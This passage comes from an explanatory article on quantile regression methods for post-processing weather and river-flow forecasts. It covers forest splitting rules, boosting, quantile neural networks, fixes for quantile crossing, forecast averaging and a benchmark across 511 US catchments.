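The variance-reducing split responds to differences between means. Suppose a raw forecast's errors were −1 and 1 degrees on two calm days and −3 and 3 on two stormy days. Both groups have a mean of zero, so separating them doesn't reduce the sum of squared deviations, which is 20 before the split and 2 + 18 after it. But the two groups need intervals of very different widths. *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (2024) also notes that squared error gives no guidance when a predictor changes the distribution but not the mean.

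Athey and colleagues showed the consequence in a simulation. They drew 2,000 cases with 40 predictors, of which only the first mattered. The outcome had mean zero throughout, but its standard deviation rose from 1 to 2 where that predictor became positive, so the true 0.9 quantile rose from 1.28 to 2.56. Meinshausen's forest missed this change entirely, although it did detect a shift in the mean in a companion test. The consistency theorem gives little assurance at this sample size. With leaves of about ten cases, a path down the tree contains fewer than eight splits. If the splits fell on the 40 predictors at random, fewer than one path in five would include the one that matters.

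The weakness matters most for forests trained on the errors of a nearly unbiased base model, because the mean error varies little with the predictors and most of what the forest can learn is about the spread. The problem is probably milder for river flow or rain, where larger expected amounts usually come with larger uncertainty, so splits that separate the means also separate the spreads.

Athey and colleagues' remedy, the generalized random forest, changes the splits but keeps the weights. At each node the algorithm computes the quantile of interest, labels each case 1 if its outcome lies above that value and 0 otherwise, and runs an ordinary regression split on the labels. For several quantiles, it labels each case by the interval between quantiles that contains its outcome, then picks the split that best separates the labels. Stormy days then stand out because their errors fall into the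 outer intervals. One forest still produces all the quantiles, so they do not cross. In the simulation the new forest picked up the jump in spread. It also gave smoother quantile curves, but because of honesty rather than the new splits. Athey and colleagues say they do not claim it is always better than Meinshausen's forest. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) describes a version for rain that chooses the quantile level for each split from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

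Schlosser and colleagues' distributional forests instead use a family of distributions chosen in advance. For daily rain, this is a normal curve with all probability below zero moved to zero. In each node, the forest fits the mean and standard deviation by maximum likelihood, then computes how strongly each case pulls each parameter up or down. Predictors related to either pull become candidates for the split. In the four-case example, the fitted variance is 5. The squared errors of 9 on stormy days pull the standard deviation up and those of 1 on calm days pull it down, so the forest can detect the split on storminess. The final forecast is a curve from the chosen family that maximises the likelihood of the past outcomes under the forest weights. Unlike a QRF, it can assign probability beyond the largest recorded value, but it assumes the distribution's shape. At Axams, a station in Tyrol,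 these forests had a CRPS about 5.5% better than EMOS. However, they used 80 predictors and EMOS used two, so the gain can't be attributed to the splitting rule alone.

Splitting on the CRPS does not require assuming a parametric family of distributions. The CRPS applies to a whole distribution, so the algorithm can score each leaf's outcomes against their own distribution and choose the split that lowers the average score most. In the four-case example, the score falls from 1.25 to 1.00. A naive search is slow because it rebuilds the distribution for every possible threshold. Duchemin and Obozinski (2025), in *Efficient distributional regression trees learning algorithms for calibrated non-parametric probabilistic forecasts*, update running sums instead, which cuts the work per predictor from the order of $n^3\log n$ to $n\log n$, the same order as an ordinary split. They also developed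 splits on the sum of several pinball losses.

They point out another problem, which also affects ordinary splits. The outcomes used to build a leaf's distribution are also used to score it, so a split never appears to make the score worse. Their correction scores each case against a distribution built without that case, and the algorithm stops when no split improves the corrected score. With only four cases, the corrected score worsens from 2.22 before the calm-versus-stormy split to 4.00 after it, so the tree would rightly not make that split without more evidence.

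Not every new criterion addresses spread. Shi, Shepherd and Li (2026), in *Wilcoxon Random Forests for Robust Distributional Prediction*, replace the outcomes in each node by their ranks and then split as usual. A few extreme values therefore have little influence, and the forest has exactly the same structure whether the outcome is river flow or its logarithm. The criterion can be written in terms of $U$, the share of pairs in which the outcome on the left exceeds the one on the right, counting ties as half:

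$$\Delta_{\text{rank}} = n\,n_L n_R\left(U-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

For the calm and stormy days, $U$ is exactly one half, so the reduction is zero, as it is for squared error. Shi and colleagues report better quantiles than QRF in simulations with skewed outcomes or changing spread, but their rule gives no reduction when the change of spread is purely symmetric.

The effect of the splitting rule is less clear on real data than in the constructed examples. *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) compared splits on squared error, absolute error and the pinball loss over 20 random seeds. Splitting on the pinball loss gave the best results at some quantile levels, including 0.95, but not consistently across levels and data sets, and splitting on the loss for one level did not always reduce the loss at that level. In post-processing, it makes sense to use these rules as a check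 on an ordinary QRF. If its intervals are too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones while overall coverage looks right, the splits may be missing differences in spread.

### Which predictors matter

A forest of a thousand trees is too large to read, so users rely on summaries of how much each predictor contributes. The usual summary, permutation importance, is how much the score worsens when one predictor's values are shuffled among the cases and the forest is run again. Schlosser and colleagues calculated it with the CRPS at Axams. Forecasts of total rain and of the water condensed in the air column ranked highest, each in several versions, such as ensemble means, spreads and afternoon totals. Because related predictors like these share much of the same information, shuffling one may worsen the score only slightly, so low importance does not show that the underlying quantity is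 unimportant.

Nakamura and Shiraishi define importance for a given quantile as the increase in expected pinball loss when the forest has to do without a predictor:

$$V_\tau = \mathbb E\bigl[\rho_\tau(Y-q_{\tau,\text{without}}(X))\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\rho_\tau(Y-q_\tau(X))\bigr].$$

A predictor's importance can thus differ by quantile level. The ensemble spread, for example, may matter a great deal at the 0.95 quantile and hardly at all at the median. To estimate a predictor's importance, they fit one forest with it and one without it on half of the data, then compare the forests' losses on the other half.

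The size of the subsample used to grow each tree determines whether the estimate supports a confidence interval. If the subsample grows more slowly than the square root of the archive size, the estimate's error is approximately normal and standard intervals are valid. If it grows faster, a systematic bias outweighs the random error and the intervals can miss the true value almost every time. Applied literally to an archive of 10,000 cases, this limit would allow fewer than 100 cases per tree, whereas a bootstrap tree uses about 6,300 distinct cases. Correcting for the bias raises the limit only to about the two-thirds power of the archive size, or some 460 cases. In theory, the subsample must also be large enough to keep the forest's own bias small, and this minimum rises with the number of predictors. Once it exceeds the square root of the archive size, no subsample size permits standard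 intervals. In a forest with dozens of weather predictors, importance scores can suggest which inputs to examine, but they cannot serve as significance tests.

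## How do the other quantile learners work, and how are they combined?

A QRF estimates quantiles by weighting past outcomes. Most other quantile learners model each quantile as a function of the predictors and choose the function with the lowest average pinball loss over the archive. The function can be a straight line, a sum of small trees or a neural network, and this choice largely determines which relationships the learner can represent and the kinds of errors it makes.

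### Linear quantile regression

The simplest choice is a linear function with its own coefficients at every level:

$$q_\tau(x)=\beta_0(\tau)+\beta_1(\tau)\,x_1+\dots+\beta_p(\tau)\,x_p .$$

*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced this method. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces the median case, where the line minimises the sum of absolute errors, to Boscovich and Laplace in the 18th century, but knows of no one who considered other quantile levels before the 1970s.

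The balance of gains and losses that makes the quantile the best single number also holds for a line: at the minimum of the pinball loss, about a share $\tau$ of the cases lies below it. Tilting the line gives a further condition for each predictor, because a tilt moves the line most where the predictor is large. Together, the conditions are approximately

$$\sum_i \bigl(\tau-\mathbb 1\{y_i<q_\tau(x_i)\}\bigr)=0,\qquad \sum_i x_{ij}\bigl(\tau-\mathbb 1\{y_i<q_\tau(x_i)\}\bigr)=0 .$$

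The share of cases below the fitted line matches the quantile level only approximately, because the line passes exactly through a few cases, normally as many as it has coefficients. With 4,000 days and five coefficients, between 3,595 and 3,600 days lie below the fitted 0.9 quantile.

Because the slopes can differ between quantile levels, the method can represent a predictor that changes only the spread. Suppose the raw forecast's errors were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 degrees on five calm days and −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 degrees on five stormy days. With storminess as the only predictor, coded 0 or 1, the fit reduces to the sample quantiles of each group. The 0.7 quantile is 0.5 on calm days and 2 on stormy days, and the 0.3 quantile is −0.5 on calm days and −2 on stormy days. The slope is therefore 1.5 at the 0.7 level and −1.5 at the 0.3 level, although the mean error is zero in both groups.

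A straight line can meet the two conditions above and still fit a curved quantile badly. If the true quantile curves upwards, the line can have the right share of cases below it but run too high in the middle and too low at both ends. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome was the square of the predictor plus skewed noise. Linear quantile regression made large errors at every quantile level.

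One remedy is to transform the predictors. Kocsis and Baran used smooth curves (cubic splines) of the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in place of straight lines. The model remains linear in its coefficients, so standard linear programming still finds the exact minimum. They also modelled the logarithm of wind speed, which keeps the forecasts from falling meaningfully below zero. This works because quantiles, unlike means, carry over under any increasing transformation, so the exponential of the 0.9 quantile of log speed is the 0.9 quantile of speed.

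Linear quantile regression needs almost no tuning beyond choosing the predictors and, with splines, a penalty that keeps the curves smooth. It is also insensitive to outliers, since raising an outcome that is already above the fitted line doesn't change the fit. The drawback is that the size of a record flood has no effect on the fitted quantiles once it exceeds them.

### Gradient boosting

Boosting builds a strong learner by adding up many weak ones, each of which corrects what the previous ones left over. The weak learner is usually a small regression tree. For quantiles, each round starts from the negative gradient of the pinball loss, which is the direction in which each forecast should move:

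$$g_i=-\frac{\partial \rho_\tau(y_i-q_i)}{\partial q_i}=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } y_i>q_i,\\ \tau-1 & \text{if } y_i<q_i .\end{cases}$$

The algorithm fits a tree to these values, which groups cases whose forecasts should move in the same direction. Common software then computes the $\tau$ quantile of the remaining errors in each leaf and adds a fraction of it, set by the learning rate, to the forecast.

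For the ten calm and stormy days used earlier, with $\tau=0.7$, boosting starts from one value for all days, say 0.75, which has seven of the ten errors below it. The gradient is 0.7 on the three days above (one calm, two stormy) and −0.3 on the others. It averages −0.1 over the calm days and 0.1 over the stormy ones, so a tree fitted to it can separate the groups, even though the errors themselves have the same mean in both. After subtracting 0.75, the errors have a 0.7 quantile of −0.25 on calm days and 1.25 on stormy days. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the forecasts by a tenth of these amounts, to 0.725 and 0.875.

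The number of rounds matters most. In the example, the correct value for the stormy group is 2, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the forecast is 1.56 after ten rounds and 1.99 after fifty. If boosting stops too soon, all forecasts stay close to the overall quantile of the archive. If it continues too long in a real archive with many predictors, the trees start to fit individual days. Forecasters choose the number of rounds, the learning rate and the depth of the trees together, by the pinball loss on data that the trees have not seen. Papacharalampous and colleagues note that this tuning takes a lot of computation on large archives, and that random forests often do better in practice because they work well with little tuning.

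Boosting has difficulty with high quantiles because the gradient depends only on whether the outcome fell above or below the forecast. In an 11-year daily archive, only about 20 days exceed the 0.995 quantile, and the trees must learn from those days when to raise the forecast. Like forests, tree-based boosting also gives constant forecasts beyond the range of predictor values in the archive.

The weak learner can also be a straight line in a single predictor. A sum of such lines is linear, so boosting them represents the same relationships as linear quantile regression but approaches the solution gradually. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) describes the usual scheme and applies it to EMOS with forecasts of 60 additional weather variables. All coefficients start at zero, and each round updates only the coefficient of the predictor most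 correlated with the gradient. Stopping early leaves out predictors the algorithm never picked and keeps the other coefficients small. This helps with dozens of predictors but offers little with two or three. Too few rounds also leave the slopes too flat, which would make the error intervals too narrow at high river flows if errors grow with the flow.

### Quantile regression neural networks

A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple units. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function $g$, such as $g(z)=\max(0,z)$. With one hidden layer of $K$ units, the forecast quantile is

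$$q_\tau(x)=b_\tau+\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\tau k}\;g\Bigl(a_k+\sum_j w_{kj}x_j\Bigr).$$

With enough hidden units, the network can approximate almost any smooth relationship. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps that lower the pinball loss. One network can produce all the quantiles, because the levels share the hidden units and only $b_\tau$ and $v_{\tau k}$ differ between them. Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, used a network with 51 outputs, one per level, for solar power in Hungary. The pinball loss has a corner at zero, where its gradient is undefined, so they replaced the corner with a tiny parabola.

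Summing the losses over all levels gives the middle of the distribution more influence than the tails. If the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect quantile forecast has an expected pinball loss of 0.40 at the median but only 0.10 at level 0.95. Brettin and Zanna tried weighting the levels to even this out, but the weights made little difference to accuracy.

Networks need more tuning than the other learners. For each plant, Mayer and colleagues ran an automated search of 100 trials, covering networks with one or two hidden layers of 5 to 200 units, four nonlinear functions, and wide ranges of learning rate and batch size (the number of cases per training step). They split the four training years into five-day blocks, using three days of each block to train the network, the fourth to decide when to stop training, and the fifth to compare settings. Because weather on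 adjacent days is related, this split probably favours slightly overfitted settings more than a test on separate years would.

The most common problem with neural networks is overfitting. In the 2019 paper *Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation*, penalties on the network's weights did not prevent it, so the study selected predictors step by step. Papacharalampous and colleagues add that surplus predictors can harm a network, whereas forests tolerate them well, and that networks extrapolate poorly. A network's results also depend on its random starting weights. Brettin and Zanna trained each of their networks from 100 different starts to compare designs fairly, and the wind-gust study trained ten networks of each kind and combined them.

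### Networks that output a whole quantile function

A network with 51 outputs has nothing to offer for levels in between, except by interpolation. Bremnes (2020), in *Ensemble Postprocessing Using Quantile Function Regression Based on Neural Networks and Bernstein Polynomials*, instead let the network output the coefficients of a curve that gives the quantile at every level:

$$Q(\tau\mid x)=\sum_{j=0}^{d}\alpha_j(x)\binom dj\,\tau^j(1-\tau)^{d-j}.$$

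The terms after the coefficients are the Bernstein polynomials, which depend only on the level $\tau$. Suppose $d=3$ and the network returns the coefficients 2, 4, 5 and 10 for tomorrow's wind speed in metres per second. The median is then $(2+3\cdot4+3\cdot5+10)/8=4.9$, the 0.1 quantile is 2.6 and the 0.9 quantile is 8.6. The distribution is skewed to the right, although no one specified its shape. Training minimises the average pinball loss over a fixed grid of levels, such as 1%, 2%, …, 99%.

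The slope of the curve is

$$Q'(\tau\mid x)=d\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\bigl(\alpha_{j+1}-\alpha_j\bigr)\binom{d-1}{j}\tau^j(1-\tau)^{d-1-j},$$

so the quantiles cannot decrease as long as the coefficients don't. The wind-gust study guaranteed this by having the network output the first coefficient and the non-negative increments between successive coefficients, which also improved the forecasts. By contrast, *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (2023) reports that restricting the coefficients limited what the model could express. That study left them free and met no crossing in its tests, although nothing ruled it out.

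The degree $d$ must also be tuned. A higher degree allows more complicated shapes but makes the estimates noisier. Bremnes used 8, the wind-gust study obtained better calibrated forecasts with 12, and Mayer and colleagues searched between 6 and 15. The curve equals its first coefficient at $\tau=0$ and its last at $\tau=1$, so the forecast distribution is bounded, and the wind forecast above gives no probability to speeds over 10 metres per second.

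Another way to cover all levels is to use $\tau$ as a predictor and constrain the network's output to increase with it, as in the monotone network that Alex Cannon developed and the solar radiation study used. Each archive case then appears in the training data once per level. A distributional regression network instead assumes a fixed family of distributions, as EMOS does, and learns only the distribution's parameters, such as its mean and standard deviation, from the predictors. It is simpler to train, but its forecasts have the wrong shape when the chosen family doesn't fit the data.

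### Quantile crossing

A learner that estimates each quantile separately can forecast a higher quantile below a lower one. Each fit has its own estimation error, which can exceed the gap between neighbouring quantiles where they are close together or cases are scarce. Fits that are straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere. Suppose the fitted 0.8 quantile of river flow is $1+0.5x$ and the 0.9 quantile is $2+0.4x$, where $x$ is the raw forecast. The order is correct below a forecast of 10, but at a forecast of 15 the 0.8 quantile is 8.5 and the 0.9 quantile is 8.0. Crossing of this kind is therefore most likely at unusually high forecasts.

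Estimating all quantile levels in one network does not prevent the quantiles from crossing. In one of Brettin and Zanna's simulations, networks with 19 outputs produced crossed quantiles in more than 25% of test cases on average.

The cheapest remedy is to sort the forecast quantiles. It can never worsen the total pinball loss, as a rearranged form of the loss shows:

$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\tau\,(y-q)+\max(q-y,\,0).$$

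The second term does not depend on the level, so exchanging two values leaves its sum unchanged. Only the first term changes, and if the lower level $\tau_1$ has the larger value $a$ and the higher level $\tau_2$ the smaller value $b$, exchanging them reduces the loss by $(\tau_2-\tau_1)(a-b)$. In the river example this is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, whatever the outcome. Papacharalampous and colleagues used a different repair, raising the higher quantile to the value of the lower one. It works well if the higher quantile was the faulty one but can make the loss worse if it wasn't:

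| Repair | 0.8 quantile | 0.9 quantile | Total loss if the flow is 5 | Total loss if the flow is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 6.40 |
| Sorting | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.95 | 6.35 |
| Raising the higher quantile | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.05 | 5.95 |

Sorting puts the quantiles in order but doesn't correct the fit that made them cross. Other methods address crossing during training. Kocsis and Baran guarantee the right order by adding constraints to the linear programme that fits their spline curves. Brettin and Zanna added a penalty to the network's loss, proportional to $\sum_j \max(0,\,q_{\tau_j}-q_{\tau_{j+1}})$, which is zero when the quantiles are in order. The penalty cut the share of crossed forecasts in the simulation above from more than 25% to less than 3%. However, a penalty applies only to the training cases, so it doesn't guarantee the right order for new ones. *On-line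 conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) sorts the quantiles for this reason.

A third group of networks is designed so that the quantiles cannot cross. The simplest forecasts the lowest quantile and a positive increment for each further level. Brettin and Zanna found that this design predicted worse than ordinary networks on all three of their simulated data sets, probably because errors in the increments add up toward the highest levels. The non-crossing network that Mayer and colleagues tested instead adds a layer before the output that keeps the quantiles in order. Its CRPS, as a share of average power output, was 18.20%, nearly the same as the 18.18% for the ordinary quantile network and the 18.19% for the Bernstein network.

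### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

Forecasters often have several predictive distributions for the same outcome, from different learners, different base models or repeated training of one network. Quantile averaging combines them by taking the mean of their 0.1 quantiles, the mean of their 0.2 quantiles, and so on. Probability averaging instead takes the mean of their probabilities at each threshold. Bayesian model averaging, a common method in weather forecasting, is a weighted version of probability averaging.

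The two can give very different results. Suppose forecast A for a road surface temperature is a normal distribution with mean −2 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, and forecast B is the same but with mean 2 °C.

| Forecast | Central 80% interval (°C) | Width | Probability below −1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.28 to −0.72 | 2.56 | 69% |
| B | 0.72 to 3.28 | 2.56 | 0.02% |
| Average of quantiles | −1.28 to 1.28 | 2.56 | 7% |
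| Average of probabilities | −2.84 to 2.84 | 5.68 | 35% |

Quantile averaging yields a normal distribution centred on 0 °C, a temperature that is unlikely under both forecasts. Probability averaging keeps a separate peak for each forecast, so their disagreement widens the combined distribution. If A and B are well calibrated, such a large disagreement should be rare, and their widths already account for each forecast's errors, so the extra width makes the average too wide over many days. If A and B are each too narrow, the extra width may correct this.

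Averaging quantiles has a guarantee that follows from the shape of the pinball loss. Because the loss is convex,

$$\rho_\tau\Bigl(y-\tfrac{q_A+q_B}{2}\Bigr)\le\tfrac12\,\rho_\tau(y-q_A)+\tfrac12\,\rho_\tau(y-q_B),$$

so the averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasts do on average. For 0.9 quantiles of 8 and 12 and an outcome of 10, the separate losses are 1.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 1.0, while the averaged quantile of 10 has a loss of 0. The guarantee does not extend to the best single forecast, which can still beat the average. But since no one knows in advance which forecast will be best at a given site, averaging is a cheap protection against choosing badly. Averages of ordered quantiles also remain in order.

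*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) shows that averaging the coefficients of Bernstein networks gives the same result as averaging their quantiles, because the quantile curve is linear in its coefficients. The outputs of ten trained networks can therefore be combined into one set of coefficients per forecast.

### Learned weights and quantile regression averaging

Equal weights ignore differences in skill. Stacking learns the weights from data by choosing those that minimise the average pinball loss of

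$$q_\tau(x)=\sum_k w_k\,q_{\tau,k}(x),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1 .$$

*Hydrological post-processing using stacked generalization of quantile regression algorithms* (2019) combined linear quantile regression and quantile regression forests in this way for river catchments across the United States. The weights need data that the learners did not train on, because a forest fits its own training cases closely and would get too much weight on them. River forecasters therefore need separate periods for fitting the base model, training the learners and learning the weights, which shortens the record available for each.

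Weights can also differ by level, since one learner may be better in the middle and another in the tails, but this can make the combined quantiles cross again. If learner A forecasts 9 and 10 for the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles and learner B forecasts 7.5 and 8.5, putting all the weight on A at level 0.8 and on B at level 0.9 gives a 0.8 quantile of 9, above the 0.9 quantile of 8.5. When the learners have similar skill, the loss changes little with the weights, so the estimated weights are mostly noise. Studies of electricity prices and of river flow describe equal weights as hard to beat in practice.

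Quantile regression averaging, which Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron proposed for electricity prices in 2015, starts from single-valued forecasts instead of distributions. It is a linear quantile regression with the forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_m$ as predictors:

$$q_\tau=\beta_0(\tau)+\beta_1(\tau)f_1+\dots+\beta_m(\tau)f_m .$$

Linear quantile regression corrects bias, weights the forecasts and sets the interval's width from past errors in one step. If the forecasts are sorted by size, it can also use the gap between them to set the width. Suppose the fitted quantiles are $q_{0.1}=-1+0.8L+0.2H$ and $q_{0.9}=1+0.2L+0.8H$, where $L$ is the lower of two forecasts and $H$ the higher. When both forecasts are 10, the interval runs from 9 to 11. When they are 10 and 14, it runs from 9.8 to 14.2, more than twice as wide.

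Mayer and colleagues' linear model has this form. Its 51 predictors are the 50 interchangeable ensemble members, sorted, and the unperturbed member. With 52 coefficients at each of 51 quantile levels, it has 2,652 coefficients per plant. Neighbouring sorted members are nearly equal, so the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. Such a model needs a long archive, and theirs covered four years.

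### One system for many weather models

*A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues, 2020) combines QRF with quantile averaging to forecast road surface temperatures in Britain. The input forecasts came from several Met Office models, including global models that run to seven days ahead, detailed British ones, and a forecast for the next six hours. Most gave a single value, but one was a 12-member ensemble. Kirkwood and colleagues sorted its members at each hour and treated each rank as a separate model, because the differences between interchangeable members would otherwise inflate the estimated errors.

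The system uses a single forest to learn an error distribution for each model. The forest has only two predictors, the lead time and the model type, and trains on the errors of the previous 14 days. That is about 50,000 errors, because the models have forecast each hour about 150 times by the time it arrives. Each of the 250 trees grows to full depth on 128 cases, so a tree contributes roughly one past error to each forecast. The system adds the error quantiles to a model's current forecast to get that model's predictive distribution. It then averages the quantiles of all the models available for that hour, interpolates between the averaged quantiles and adds exponentially decaying tails.

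Kirkwood and colleagues chose quantile averaging partly because fewer models are available at longer lead times, with only one forecast left at the longest. Averaging probabilities would add the disagreement between models to the forecast spread at short range but add nothing at the longest range, even though the true uncertainty grows with lead time. In 200 test cases, 94.7% of the observations fell inside the 95% interval. The system had a better CRPS than the raw forecasts, and training took three to four seconds on a laptop. Kirkwood and colleagues did not compare it with EMOS or any other post-processing method.

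The intervals were too wide at the shortest lead times and too narrow at the longest. Kirkwood and colleagues suggest that leaves at either end of the lead-time range extend towards the middle and pick up errors typical of other lead times. Averaging may also make the intervals too wide. If two calibrated forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the averaged quantiles keep the original width, so a nominal 80% interval contains 93% of outcomes. The effect is smaller for real weather models, whose errors are positively correlated, but it should be largest at short range, where the most models are available.

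A further consequence of the design follows from writing out the combined quantile. With $M$ models, current forecasts $f_m$ and error quantiles $q_\tau(e_m)$,

$$q_\tau=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_\tau(e_m).$$

Today's forecasts affect only the first term, which shifts the whole distribution. The width depends on the lead time and the errors of the past two weeks, so the interval is no wider on a night when the models disagree about cloud than on one when they agree. In preliminary tests, weighting the models by skill made a negligible difference. Kirkwood and colleagues acknowledge that averaging probabilities may represent extreme outcomes better, because it retains the disagreement between models.

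## Which learner works best across hundreds of river catchments?

No learner is best for every catchment, quantile level and score. On 511 American catchments, an unweighted average of six learners' predictions scored best overall, but it beat linear quantile regression, the simplest and fastest of the six, by at most about 3.5%. The gaps are wider at the outermost quantiles, and one of the learners occasionally fails completely.

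### The benchmark on American catchments

Papacharalampous and colleagues applied the two-stage procedure to catchments with little human influence and a wide range of climates. Each catchment had its own learners, trained on 11 years of daily errors from the rainfall-runoff model GR4J. The next 11 years served as the test, about two million catchment-days in all. The only predictors were GR4J's simulated flows. The six learners were:

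- linear quantile regression;
- a forest with ordinary regression splits, as in Meinshausen's QRF;
- a generalized random forest, which splits on quantile labels;
- gradient boosting with trees;
- boosting with straight lines;
- a quantile regression neural network.

The seventh method averaged the quantiles of the other six with equal weights. Each method was tested with three sets of predictors, which combined the same day's simulated flow with those of the previous one, two or three days. Linear regression with the smallest set was the reference, and the percentages below are differences from it in the median catchment unless stated otherwise.

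Papacharalampous and colleagues did not tune the learners, because tuning at hundreds of sites would take far more computing than routine forecasting allows. Linear boosting and tree boosting both ran for 2,000 rounds at every site. The neural network had one random start and one hidden unit, and a network with one hidden unit can only fit a curve to one weighted sum of the predictors, which makes it a close relative of linear regression. The benchmark therefore ranks the methods as a forecasting office might run them without tuning, and careful tuning could change the order.

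### Results by quantile level

Boosted trees gave the narrowest intervals, about 9% narrower than the reference at the 90% level, but they also had the least accurate coverage for most intervals at the 60% level and above. This is probably because they overfit after 2,000 rounds without early stopping, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. Linear regression and the neural network usually had the most accurate coverage. The average gap between actual and nominal coverage across the catchments differed by up to five percentage points between learners.

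The average of all six learners did best overall on the interval score and the pinball loss. It improved the interval score by about 1.5% to 2.5% for intervals of 90% and wider. It did worse than linear regression only at the two lowest quantile levels, 0.005 and 0.0125. The forests matched or beat the average between levels 0.3 and 0.8, with a fraction of the computation.

| Learner | Where it did well | Where it did poorly | Computing time (1 = fastest) |
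|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | Lowest quantiles; third-best above level 0.9 | Central quantiles | 1 |
| Forest, ordinary splits | Levels 0.2 to 0.8 | Intervals of 90% and wider | 2 |
| Forest, quantile splits | Levels 0.2 to 0.8 | Intervals of 90% and wider | 3 |
| Boosted trees | Better than linear regression at levels 0.4 to 0.8, but never best | Intervals of 60% and wider | 4 |
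| Boosted straight lines | Coverage of intervals of 95% and wider | Highest quantiles | 5 |
| Neural network | Better than linear regression at levels from 0.025 up | Failed in 10 catchments | 6 |
| Average of all six | Every level above 0.0125 | Two lowest levels | 7 |

At a few of the outermost levels, the tree methods differed from the other learners by up to about 20%. Papacharalampous and colleagues suggest that this is because trees cannot extrapolate beyond the training data. That explains the 0.995 quantile better than the ends of a 90% interval, which lie well inside the range of errors in an 11-year archive. Trees also cannot extrapolate to predictor values outside the archive, and this probably matters too. If the 0.95 quantile of a catchment's error is always 20% of the simulated flow, and the highest simulated flows in the archive are about 50 millimetres a day, a linear fit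 correctly gives an error quantile of 20 for a simulated flow of 100. A forest puts that day in the same leaves as the days near 50 and gives about 10.

Adding more predictors improved the forests by up to about 1.5% and the average by about 1%, but linear regression gained almost nothing. Adding the earlier days changed the coverage errors by at most one percentage point, much less than switching learners did.

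### High and low flows

Papacharalampous and colleagues also grouped the test days by observed flow into 100 percentile classes, based on each catchment's 34-year record. Every learner's intervals were fairly reliable in the middle half of the flows and unreliable at both ends, especially in the lowest quarter. By the interval score, linear regression was mostly best in the top quarter of flows and the forests were mostly best in the lower half. The neural network was among the best in the middle half.

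These rankings are weaker evidence than the overall scores because sorting by the observed outcome distorts the comparison, as a later section explains. Forecasters also cannot choose a learner by the observed flow, which is unknown when they issue the forecast, so any switch between learners would have to depend on the raw forecast.

### Ten failed networks

In 10 of the 511 catchments, about 2%, the neural network's intervals were tens of times wider than those of linear regression, or more. Papacharalampous and colleagues attribute this to poor fits. The network was trained from a single random start, so there was no second fit to use instead. The failures barely affect the published medians over catchments, but they would show up in a mean.

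The failures also affect the average of the six learners. Averaging quantiles averages the interval widths too, so if five learners give an interval of width 1 and the sixth gives 60, the combined interval has a width of 65/6, or nearly 11. The median of the six quantiles would barely change. Papacharalampous and colleagues instead propose comparing the network's interval width with that of linear regression and dropping the network when the two differ greatly. This check needs no observations, so it can be done before the flow occurs. They did not apply it in the benchmark, so the average's scores include the effect of the failures.

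### Computing time

On an ordinary personal computer, linear regression was by far the fastest method. Averaging the six learners was the slowest because it requires running all of them, and it took more than ten times as long as the forest with quantile splits. The neural network was the slowest single learner, even though it had only one hidden unit. With 511 catchments and three sets of predictors, a forest needs 1,533 fits, while a learner that fits each of the 17 quantile levels separately needs 26,061. Linear regression also needs a separate fit for each level, but each fit is a small problem.

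### Why the differences are small

The relationship between rain and flow is strongly non-linear, because wet soil sheds far more water than dry soil. The base model, GR4J, accounts for much of this by tracking the water stored in the catchment, so the learners have to model a relationship between simulated and observed flow that is much closer to a straight line. Papacharalampous and colleagues point out that learners differed more in an earlier study that forecast flow without a rainfall-runoff model, so the gaps could be wider or narrower with another base model. All the learners also used the same few predictors, and none can recover information missing from those predictors.

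Small differences in score can still matter, because the pinball loss is flat near its minimum. If the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected loss of a forecast $q$ at level $\tau$ is

$$\mathbb E\,\rho_\tau(y-q)=\varphi(q)+q\,\bigl(\Phi(q)-\tau\bigr).$$

At the 0.9 level, the best forecast is 1.28, with an expected loss of 0.1755. A forecast of 1.03 has a loss of 0.1817, which is 3.5% worse, but 15% of outcomes exceed it instead of 10%. That is a large error for a dam operator who has planned for one exceedance in ten days, so reducing the loss by 2% or 3% may be worthwhile.

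Much larger gains are suspect. Papacharalampous and colleagues note that improvements of 50% or more often appear in the literature, and attribute them to small data sets, by chance or by design. Their own gains over hundreds of catchments were mostly below 3%.

### Choosing without a best algorithm

Hydrologists often explain such results with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It implies that all learners perform equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems. But real catchments are a tiny, orderly subset of those problems, so the theorem doesn't rule out one learner being best for every catchment. The stronger evidence against a single best learner is that the leading learner in the benchmark changed with the quantile level.

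The choice depends on which quantiles users need and how much computing is available. Linear quantile regression is a sound default when time is short, since its pinball loss is at most about 3.5% worse than that of the learners' average. A forest suits users who care about the middle of the distribution. The average is the safest choice for a full set of quantiles, as long as a check removes failed members. Papacharalampous and colleagues also suggest using different learners for different quantile levels, but this can bring back quantile crossing. The rankings by level also come from the same test years that would be used to justify the choice, so the forecaster should confirm them on other data.

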